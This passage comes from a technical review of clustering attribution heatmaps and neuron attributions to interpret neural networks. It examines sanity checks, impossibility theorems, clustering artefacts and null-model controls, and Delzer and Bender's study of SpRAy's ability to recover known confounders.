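For every neuron in a circuit and every prompt, ADAG computes two lists. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next words. ADAG takes the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists, $s_{\text{in}}$, and between their output lists, $s_{\text{out}}$, replaces negative values with zero, and combines the two by their harmonic mean:

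$$s = \frac{2\, s_{\text{in}}\, s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}.$$

It averages this over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering with the same normalised Laplacian as SpRAy. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and language models write a label for each cluster.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For values of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions, $s_{\text{out}}$ is negative and their combined similarity is zero. This avoids the old problem of cancelling signs. With 64 clusters, practically no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% when Arora and colleagues ran K-means on the combined lists. The clusters are not well separated, though, with a silhouette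 score of only 0.19.

A cluster of neurons has an advantage over a cluster of heatmaps because researchers can switch it off. Arora and colleagues first tried this on questions about state capitals. Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had found the state but not its capital. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects fit the labels and earlier manual work, which found that the model first recalls the state and then its capital. Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own. The researchers also found clusters that changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

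The method worked less well on addition. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for a set of 10,000 two-digit additions, grouped the neurons into 256 clusters, and examined 18 + 24 in detail. Many clusters had a recognisable pattern. One was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when it was even. This agrees with earlier findings that language models add by combining many rough rules of thumb. But when they switched off each cluster in the circuit, or doubled its activity, the model's top answer was still 42 every time. The probability of 42 stayed above 90% after most of these changes and never fell below 70%.

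Some of the smaller effects do match the labels. Removing one of the clusters for even sums raised the combined probability of the wrong answers 41 and 43 by a few percentage points, as one would expect if the cluster normally helps to exclude odd numbers. The label "sums near 42" fits the problem exactly, so one would expect that cluster to favour 42, but the probability of 42 was higher with the cluster switched off (93.8%) than with its activity doubled (89.1%).

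If the model adds by combining many weak rules, removing one of them should change little, because the others still favor 42. Removing a cluster that plays no part in the calculation would also change little, so switching off one cluster at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. An experiment could distinguish them by switching off several clusters together, such as all those whose labels concern the size of the sum, and checking whether the model then gives an even number of the wrong size.

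## What a cluster of heatmaps does and does not show

Suppose 60 heatmaps form a cluster with their relevance in the bottom left corner, and an auditor concludes that the model recognises horses by a watermark. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Each map reports what influenced its prediction.
2. Similar maps mean similar reasons.
3. The groups exist in the data, and the algorithm did not impose them.
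4. The person reading the cluster has named the right feature.

Any of these can be false while the cluster still looks convincing on the screen.

### Whether a map reflects the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

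Plain gradient maps changed when researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Clustering such maps would mostly group photographs by their outlines.

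Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result that matters for clustering. After randomisation, the signed maps soon had no rank correlation with the originals, but their absolute values stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. A linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ shows why. With a baseline of zero, feature $i$ gets the score $w_i x_i$. Random weights scramble the signs, but a pixel with $x_i = 0$ still scores zero, and large inputs still tend to get large scores. An analyst who takes absolute values before clustering, as GAM does, throws away the part of the map that responded most to the weights. (Some forms of LRP also reduce to input times gradient in simple networks, so the same caution applies to them.)

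*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of these checks depends on the data. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the model does. The study used images with several objects and models trained on tasks in which different objects determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the original checks may therefore still be useful on some datasets, and passing them shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

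### What a score can't tell you

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a more demanding question: if someone changes a feature a little, will the output change, and in which direction? Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. (Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.)

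Take models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of $x = 2$. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$. Now compare three functions that all start at 0 and equal 1 at $x = 2$:

- The first rises steadily.
- The second reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there.
- The third climbs to 1.5 at $x = 1$ and then falls.

The score is 1 in every case, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first function, does not change that of the second, and lowers that of the third.

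Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, provided that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. Consider any rule that decides from the score alone whether the model depends on a feature. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it detects a real dependence, and its *specificity* the chance that it correctly reports none, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

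$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which a coin flip already achieves.

A guarantee about the worst-case model might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

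An auditor of heatmaps can reply that what matters is the effect of removing a whole watermark, not of making small changes to single pixels. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 equals the drop in output when $x$ goes from 2 to its baseline, a change too large for the theorem to cover. Attributions are therefore better evidence about removing a feature than about changing it slightly. The score equals the effect of removal only in simple cases, though. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 2, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 4.

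### Disagreement about faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaves on a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. *Sufficiency* keeps only the highlighted features and measures how far the model's score falls, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* removes the highlighted features, so a large fall is good. *Infidelity* compares the changes in score that the attributions predict with those that occur when the input is perturbed.

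A hypothetical model gives a photograph 0.6 points if it detects a horse, a watermark or both, and adds 0.4 for grass. A photograph with all three scores 1. One explanation of that score highlights the watermark, and another highlights the grass.

| Explanation | Fall when only this feature stays | Fall when this feature goes |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The watermark scores higher than the grass on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness. The model would make the same prediction from the watermark alone, but removing the watermark here doesn't change the prediction because the horse is still in the picture. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of measure. For someone looking for confounders, a feature that can produce the prediction by itself is a problem even if the model didn't need it for this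 photograph.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when a test removes pixels, the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that any complete method passes by definition.

Attribution scores agree only modestly with the effects of interventions when the two are compared directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts) had extracted from a model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of intervening on the features, but no detectable correlation with its direction.

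Retraining a model can also change its explanations, because when two columns of a table carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions. Suppose income ranks above spending in one trained model and below it in another. The ranking must then either change with retraining or be wrong about one of the models. Declaring a tie avoids this conflict but leaves the ranking incomplete. The problem hardly affects an audit of one fixed model, but after retraining, a cluster labelled "income" may become a cluster labelled "spending" with no change in accuracy.

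The first premise is therefore a reasonable working assumption for large effects but a poor one for small differences in score. Collecting more maps averages out random errors but not systematic ones. For example, the sizes of GAM's clusters depended heavily on the baseline, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

### One rule, two clusters

Even perfectly accurate maps can form clusters that do not correspond to different mechanisms. Let the model be

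$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2,$$

and let half the inputs lie near (5, 1) and the other half near (1, 5). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score equal to its value. Dividing by the total turns the two kinds of map into roughly (0.83, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.83). Any sensible algorithm finds two tight, well-separated clusters, and they survive resampling. But the model applies the same linear rule to every input.

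The attributions are correct. If $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, the first group did get most of its score from income and the second from savings. The clusters show which evidence contributed most to the decision, but they don't show which mechanism the model used to reach it. Plain gradients would have given the map (1, 1) for everyone and a single cluster, because they measure how strongly the model responds to each feature and ignore how much of it the input contains.

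The reverse error is also possible, because inputs that the model handles differently can have identical maps. Suppose a model computes $x_1 + x_2$ when a third feature is negative and $x_1 x_2$ when it is positive. At the inputs (2, 2, −1) and (2, 2, 1), the output is 4 both times, and Integrated Gradients gives the map (2, 2, 0) both times. But raising $x_1$ to 3 changes the output to 5 in the first case and 6 in the second.

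In these examples, we can detect a difference in mechanism by making the same change in both groups and comparing the effects. For the linear model, adding 1 to income raises the output by 1 in either cluster. If the model instead used only income for some applicants and only savings for others, the change would affect only one cluster. This test is harder to apply to photographs, since it's often unclear what "the same change" to two pictures would be.

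*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained three classifiers, including a neural network and XGBoost, on the same simulated data. The SHAP values of all three separated the same two subgroups within one class. XGBoost combines decision trees and computes its answers very differently from a neural network, so the shared clusters presumably reflect which evidence is useful for the task rather than a common mechanism.

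A cluster of heatmaps can support the conclusion that a group of predictions rests mostly on the watermark, if the other premises hold. Concluding that the model contains a separate watermark detector, which it switches on for these images, requires evidence from inside the network. Many audits need only the first claim. A bank that must not use postcodes has a problem if postcodes account for 5% of its decisions, whether through a special branch of the model or one large weight.

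### Groups that the algorithm invents

K-means and K-medoids return $K$ groups even if the data form a continuum. Suppose the inputs in the linear example are spread evenly along the line from (5, 1) to (1, 5). The maps then run continuously from (0.83, 0.17) to (0.17, 0.83). K-means with $K = 2$ cuts this line in the middle and puts the centres near (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). The average silhouette score is about 0.63, which many people would accept as a sign of real clusters.

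*Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) applied K-means to simulated points from a single bell-shaped cloud, and seven clusters had the best silhouette score. *Evaluation of the number of clusters in a data set using p-values* (2026) warns that the usual indices for choosing the number of clusters can mislead when the true number is one. SpRAy is partly protected from this error because an eigengap after the first eigenvalue can indicate a single connected cloud.

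**Resampling.** A natural test is to leave out some of the data, cluster again and see whether the groups return. Analysts often use this to choose $K$ as well, and *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind picking the number of clusters that gives the most stable result. *ERICA* (Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani, 2026) clusters a large random part of the data, assigns the held-out points to the resulting clusters, and repeats this many times. A point that was held out 30 times and landed in the same cluster 27 times scores 0.9, and a cluster's score is the average over its members. The individual scores are useful in an audit because they identify heatmaps that don't clearly belong to any cluster. When Sorooshyari and colleagues tried the method on three breast-cancer datasets, some of the clusterings did not replicate.

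They describe replicability as necessary but not sufficient, and the continuous line shows why. K-means cuts the line in the middle every time and only the maps near the cut change sides, so nearly all the others would get close to a perfect score.

von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, demonstrate this with four simulated dynamical systems, each of which traces out one connected shape. They ran each system 50 times from random starting points. The cluster centres kept falling in the same regions, far more consistently than random points on the shape would. A rule that combines seven measures of cluster quality recommended between four and eight clusters. (The rule can't return fewer than four, so its failure to find one is less striking than the stability of the centres.) A different kind of algorithm, which looks for dense regions and doesn't need $K$ in advance,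 found one cluster in every system.

Increasing $K$ can show that a boundary between clusters is arbitrary. With $K = 3$, K-means puts a centre at (0.5, 0.5) on the continuous line, where the boundary was with $K = 2$. If the data had formed two tight groups, the third cluster would have split one of them and left the other intact. Other settings are worth varying too. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* ran many versions of a cluster analysis on patients with depression and found that the number of clusters varied between versions. Many versions also produced clusters from data that had no structure.

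**Structureless data.** The most informative comparison is with artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no groups. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, re-examined a well-known claim that brain scans divide depression into four subtypes. Following the original procedure on 187 other patients, they got a best solution of three clusters. They then drew many samples of 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian with the same covariance as their data, clustered each sample in the same way, and recorded the best quality score. Structureless samples did at least as well as the real patients 45% of the time on one index and 19% on the other. The three clusters were therefore no evidence of three groups. (Nor did this show that there are no subtypes, since the patients differed from those in the original study and 187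 is not many.)

Clusters can pass such tests. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* reports two- and three-cluster solutions that outperformed both Gaussian and shuffled comparisons, in the original sample and in a separate one. In the original sample, the adjusted Rand index was still above 0.70 when 20% of participants were left out. This index measures agreement between two groupings, where 1 means they are identical and about 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

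The choice of artificial data affects whether a test finds clusters. *The elbow statistic* (2026) emphasises that significance is always relative to the null model, and a test built around one Gaussian works less well when the structureless data are spread uniformly. After scaling, the absolute scores in an attribution map add up to 1, and LIME sets most of them to zero, so the maps don't resemble a Gaussian cloud even when they contain no groups. A Gaussian test could reject "no clusters" for that reason alone, so it's safer to try several null models.

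A failed test weakens some claims more than others. von Wegner and Hermann note that dividing a continuum into regions can still be a valid way to describe it, much as a map-maker divides a slope into bands of altitude. An auditor could still report that the predictions range from those based mostly on income to those based mostly on savings, but not that there are two strategies or that 48% of applicants fall under one of them, because both numbers depend on where the algorithm happened to divide the continuum.

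### Naming the feature

Naming what the images in a cluster have in common is less reliable than it seems. A highlighted patch of snow could matter for its colour, texture or brightness, and the heatmap would be the same. Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias makes people readily accept highlighted edges around an object as an explanation, even when the picture comes from an edge detector. The problem is worse when features always occur together, because looking at those images cannot show which one the model uses.

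Only changing the suspected feature can settle this. The auditor can remove it from images that have it or add it to images that lack it, and ideally does both. In the example with the horse, the watermark and the grass, removing the watermark changed nothing because the horse was enough by itself, but pasting the watermark onto a picture of an empty road would have raised the score from 0 to 0.6. Lapuschkin and colleagues made both kinds of edit to their photographs, and the results were much more convincing than the heatmaps alone.

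Painting over a watermark leaves a smooth patch that the model may never have seen in training, and the score could fall because of the patch rather than the missing watermark. To check for this, the auditor can paint over an equally large area elsewhere in the same picture and compare the change in score, and can also try more than one filling. The auditor should also edit many images in the cluster and many outside it to see how often the effect occurs.

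Bilodeau and colleagues arrive at a similar recommendation from theory. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and the question is whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. A test that tries $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and detects a real dependence with probability

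$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n,$$

which is 92% after five tries. For a watermark of ten pixels that may matter only in certain combinations, the number rises to roughly 20,000. This is where a cluster helps, since it suggests *which* combination to try. Deleting the whole watermark takes one query per photograph.

If nobody has a good guess, a program can search for the edit. Delzer and Bender describe *counterfactual explainers*, which change an input as little as possible to flip the model's decision. Comparing the original with the changed version reveals candidates that a person may not have thought of, though someone still has to describe the difference.

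### Three controls

The problems above suggest three controls, each of which guards against a different mistake.

| Control | Mistake it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the inputs without any maps | The groups only reflect differences in the data | Whether the model uses a difference that shows up in both |
| Cluster maps from the same architecture with random weights | The groups come from the attribution method, the architecture or the input | Whether the trained model's maps are accurate |
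| Edit the suspected feature | The feature has the wrong name, or the model doesn't use it | Whether there is one mechanism or several |

The linear example fails the first two controls. The inputs near (5, 1) and (1, 5) form the same two groups before anyone computes a map. With random weights of 0.3 and −0.8, the absolute maps become about (0.65, 0.35) and (0.07, 0.93), which still form two clean clusters although the model has learned nothing. An analyst who ran either control would know not to credit the grouping to training.

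A failed control doesn't prove that the reading is false. A model may well treat indoor and outdoor photographs differently, and those photographs would form two groups even without heatmaps. The first control is then inconclusive, and the analyst has to move on to editing. Passing the random-weights control is also weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any trained network differs from a random one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* suggests a stricter comparison, with a network trained on the same images for a different task. Clusters that appear only for the task in question are more likely to reflect what the model learned to do.

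Most of the effort should probably go into the third control, because it is the only one that tests the claim an auditor wants to make. It can also support a finding that looked doubtful under the other two.

### Known subgroups in explanation space

The first control also raises the practical question of whether maps separate subgroups better than the inputs do. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives two reasons to expect that they do. Raw features come in different units, such as kilograms and years, while attributions all share the unit of the model's output. Clustering raw data also weights irrelevant features as heavily as relevant ones, whereas a feature that the model ignores gets an attribution near zero.

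In *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020) tested whether clustering explanations could recover known classes in four datasets. They merged the classes into two large groups and trained a random forest to tell the groups apart, so the model was not given the original classes. They then computed SHAP values for each case, clustered them, and compared the clusters with the original classes using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

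| Dataset | Hidden classes | Clustering the inputs | Clustering SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Artificial groups | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Types of clothing | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| UK Biobank | Age, from brain scans | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cancer Genome Atlas | Immune subtypes of tumours | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The average gain was 0.45. Reducing the data to two dimensions first gave similar results. With t-SNE, for example, the cancer data scored 0.28 for inputs and 0.73 for SHAP values.

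The weakest result came from the UK Biobank data, where Schulz and colleagues divided a continuous age range into quartiles to make four classes. Someone just below a boundary has much the same brain as someone just above it, so a clustering algorithm had little to find, with or without explanations.

The comparison gives the SHAP values one advantage, because they come from a model trained on labels and the raw inputs don't use labels. Schulz and colleagues also compared three methods of reducing the number of dimensions, none of which uses labels. In the synthetic data, the classes differ in a four-dimensional part of a table with 50 features, so shrinking the irrelevant columns could account for much of the gain. A fairer baseline would be to multiply each standardised input feature by its average importance across the dataset and cluster the result. If that did equally well, the separate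 map for each patient would have added nothing.

*SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) reports a similar result with the same ambiguity. A two-dimensional plot of its simulated inputs showed no meaningful groups, but the SHAP values formed four clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative values of two features. Anyone who knew which two features mattered could have sorted the raw data by the signs of those features and obtained the same groups.

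This may not matter much for medical research. A doctor who wants to find subtypes needs a representation that brings them out, and *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* has since applied the idea to delirium after surgery. It matters more for an audit of the model. Clustering the random forest's maps recovered types of clothing that the forest was not trained to distinguish, because shirts and trousers give it different evidence for the same answer. This is good support for reading clusters as groups of evidence, but it doesn't show that the forest handles shirts and trousers by different rules. Schulz and colleagues did not edit any features to test this.

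## How accurately clusters recover known confounders

An audit for confounders depends on the few images that break the usual pattern. If nearly every smiling face in a dataset has a bold watermark and nearly every serious face has a faint one, only the exceptions can show whether a model uses the expression or the watermark. To test whether clustering finds these exceptions, researchers can take images with known confounders, cluster their attribution maps without that information, and compare the clusters with the known confounders.

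Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study mainly compared methods for repairing models. Most of these methods need labels showing which images contain the confounder. Such labels aren't available in practice, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce them.

### Nine datasets with a known answer

The study trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on five collections of images, each with two classes.

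| Collection | What the network should recognise | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
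| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle, judged by its cell layers | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each collection except Follicles, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the confounder and 98% of the other class has the opposite value, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values and the other has ten exceptions. Follicles was too small to resample, so they kept its natural imbalance.

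The networks learned the confounders. On symmetric Squares, the network scored 97.5% on the validation images, where the confounder was correlated with the class. On a balanced test set, its *average group accuracy*, the mean of its accuracies on the four combinations of class and confounder, was 51.1%. Its accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

### Precision and recall

For each group, Delzer and Bender report the share of images SpRAy placed in it that belonged there. They call this accuracy, but the usual name is *precision*. Their counts also let readers calculate *recall*, the share of a group's true members that SpRAy found, which precision does not measure.

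In symmetric CelebA Smiling, ten serious faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group with a precision of 20%, so six were correct and 24 were wrong. Six of the ten true members is a recall of 60%. The same calculation for all the rarer groups with usable labels gives:

| Dataset and group | True size | Assigned by SpRAy | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
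| Squares, symmetric: dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares, symmetric: bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 | 82% | 90% |
| Squares, asymmetric: bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 90% |
| Smiling, symmetric: serious, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| Smiling, symmetric: smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 70% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric: tumour, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 | 73% | 80% |
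| Camelyon17, asymmetric: tumour, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 | 82% | 90% |
| Follicles: immature but large | 125 | 92 | 70 | 76% | 56% |
| Follicles: growing but small | 114 | 145 | 92 | 63% | 81% |

Precision in the common groups varied. It was at least 98% in every common group of the Squares data, but only 71.3% and 64.5% in the two healthy groups of asymmetric Camelyon17, which were equally large. On Follicles, the four groups had precisions of 87.3% (immature and small), 76.1% (immature and large), 63.4% (growing and small) and 96.5% (growing and large). (The Follicles counts are puzzling. They include 660 large growing follicles, but the study's description of the dataset mentions only 459.)

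High precision is easy to achieve when one group makes up nearly the whole class. For symmetric CelebA Smiling, one could skip clustering and assume that every smiling face has a bold watermark and every serious face a faint one. This rule labels 98.0% of the images correctly, compared with 96.4% for SpRAy, but it finds none of the 20 exceptions, while SpRAy finds 13.

With a precision of 20%, 24 of the 30 images are errors, which makes them terrible as training labels. They are still quite good as a shortlist for a person to review, because six of them are exceptions, whereas 30 serious faces picked at random would contain 0.6 on average.

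SpRAy gave no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond, for asymmetric CelebA Smiling, or for the healthy class of symmetric Camelyon17. (The study's text names the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling as the one it left out, but its tables give results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

### Clusters drawn by hand

Delzer and Bender made these labels by outlining clusters by hand. They first tried four clustering algorithms, including K-means, on the spectral embedding, but almost never got usable groups. They then made two-dimensional plots with t-SNE and with UMAP, a similar method, and drew the cluster boundaries on screen in ViRelAy.

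They suspect that the algorithms failed because the groups differed so much in size. Suppose K-means has to split 500 maps into two clusters, where 490 are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10 and the other ten lie at 13. K-means minimises the total squared distance to the cluster centres. Separating the ten outlying maps gives a total of about 4,100, while cutting the large group in half and leaving the ten with the nearer half gives about 1,300, so K-means cuts the large group. DBSCAN, which finds dense regions with gaps between them, does not favour such cuts, and it was the only algorithm that occasionally worked.

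Automatic clustering can work better on simulated tabular data. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* and *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* both recovered subgroups built into the data with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that was among the algorithms that failed on the images.

Drawing clusters by hand requires a good plot, and UMAP and t-SNE produced different ones. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but often broke the majority into several pieces. t-SNE tended to show a smooth progression from one value of the confounder to the other. For Squares, t-SNE's progression is more accurate because background brightness varies continuously. Someone who didn't know that could easily mistake UMAP's pieces for separate strategies. Similarly, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clustered the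 attributions of many models trained on data with two built-in alternatives but got five groups.

The choice of network layer affected the labels more than any other setting. For symmetric Squares, relevance from layer 6 separated bright backgrounds from dark ones, while relevance from layer 12, the second-to-last, split up the majority group and followed brightness less closely. For the more complex images, the last few layers usually worked best. The appearance of the heatmaps did not help in choosing a layer, because some clear maps of faces produced useless clusters and some poor-looking maps of squares produced excellent ones.

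*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) reports a similar dependence in a network that detects melanoma. Some of the skin photographs contain a ruler, and others have a black circle around the edge, like the view through a microscope. The circle is always in the same place, and the images with it formed a cluster in the ordinary heatmaps. The images with a ruler were scattered, and formed a cluster only when the researchers clustered relevance from the third of the network's four main blocks.

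Pahde and colleagues also describe how to use an imperfect cluster. The analyst takes a few confirmed examples, computes a concept activation vector from them, as in ClArC, and ranks the whole dataset along it. A person checks the top of the list, corrects the labels and repeats the process. The cluster therefore only needs to supply a handful of correct examples, and SpRAy supplied them even for the faces with the bold watermark.

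### Knowing what to look for

Delzer and Bender knew the confounder in advance, so they could try other layers or plots until the groups matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have arrived at the same labels. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate how well an auditor would do on unfamiliar data.

Prior knowledge also mattered in an older experiment on individual explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in one class of several image datasets. They then added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if less than 10% did.

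They then showed explanations of a dog-breed classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they would be to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible signals and others did not. These were the median ratings for the models that relied on a planted signal:

| Explanation shown | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
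|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning. Among people who were warned, only those who saw the concept scores clearly rejected them. Someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, so this result is little evidence that a concept method would help people find unknown confounders.

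The heatmaps also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the hospital tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Clustering maps like these could produce a "tag" cluster even for a model that ignores the tag.

None of the participants saw clusters, so the experiment does not test SpRAy. Clustering could have grouped the affected images, which helps when they are rare, but it would not have shown that a highlighted background mattered because it was blurred. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon challenged the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown confounders.

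Some newer audits instead start from a specific attribute that the model is suspected of using. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes clustering followed by human inspection as early work, and points to methods that compare the model's attributions with those of a second model trained to recognise the suspected attribute. This comparison gives a measurement without anyone having to interpret clusters, but only for attributes someone has already thought of.

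### The black bar

In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from the first hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and by chance all of them are in the healthy class. SpRAy grouped these images instead of separating the two hospitals' colours. In CelebA Blond, the faces in the plots often clustered by background colour instead of gender.

These groups are wrong as labels for the intended confounder, and Delzer and Bender count them as failures. But SpRAy is meant to find unsuspected confounders, and a black bar that appears only on healthy tissue is a good candidate, so an auditor of a real system would want to know about it.

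The finding about the bar may not be a discovery either, because a bar hides the tissue beneath it, so the heatmap would look different there even if the network did not use the bar. To find out, someone would have to paste the bar onto tumour images and see whether the network becomes more likely to classify them as healthy. The equivalent test for the faces is to change the background colour. Delzer and Bender left these tests for later work, and they had no labels for the new features. Until someone runs the tests, we can only suspect that the networks use these features.

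Using the intended confounder as the correct answer creates a related problem, because the confounder is a property of the images, while the heatmaps are supposed to reflect what the network uses. If a network makes little use of gender, its heatmaps shouldn't divide by gender. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) checks whether the network uses the confounder before looking for clusters. It paired five target sounds with background sounds during training, then tested whether removing the background hurt recognition. The drop was significant for four pairs, such as birds with wind, but not for dogs with a ticking clock, so failing to find a clock cluster would not have been a mistake.

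This may explain part of the failure on CelebA Blond, but not all of it. The network there relied on its confounder less than the Squares network did, with an average group accuracy of 72.7% in the symmetric version, against 51.1% for Squares. But the Follicles network had almost the same average, 72.5%, and SpRAy gave partly correct labels there. The network for asymmetric CelebA Smiling relied on the watermark so heavily that it classified only 1.0% of its worst group correctly, yet SpRAy gave no usable labels.

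Delzer and Bender put more weight on the complexity of the confounder. Gender shows in many small features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, and different faces may show different ones. Background brightness is a single property that covers most of the picture. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) leaves such cases out of its heatmap figure because a heatmap cannot usefully highlight a property like colour. This limits what a person can see in the map, but clustering can still separate the images if the relevance inside the network differs consistently, as it did for Squares.

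### What wrong labels do to a repair

Delzer and Bender ran four of their repair methods twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. RR-ClArC uses the same kind of concept activation vector as P-ClArC, but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it. The average group accuracies on Follicles were:

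| Repair | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| P-ClArC | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8% | 68.8% |

With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC made the network worse. The other three methods still improved it, though DFR and Group DRO lost most of their benefit.

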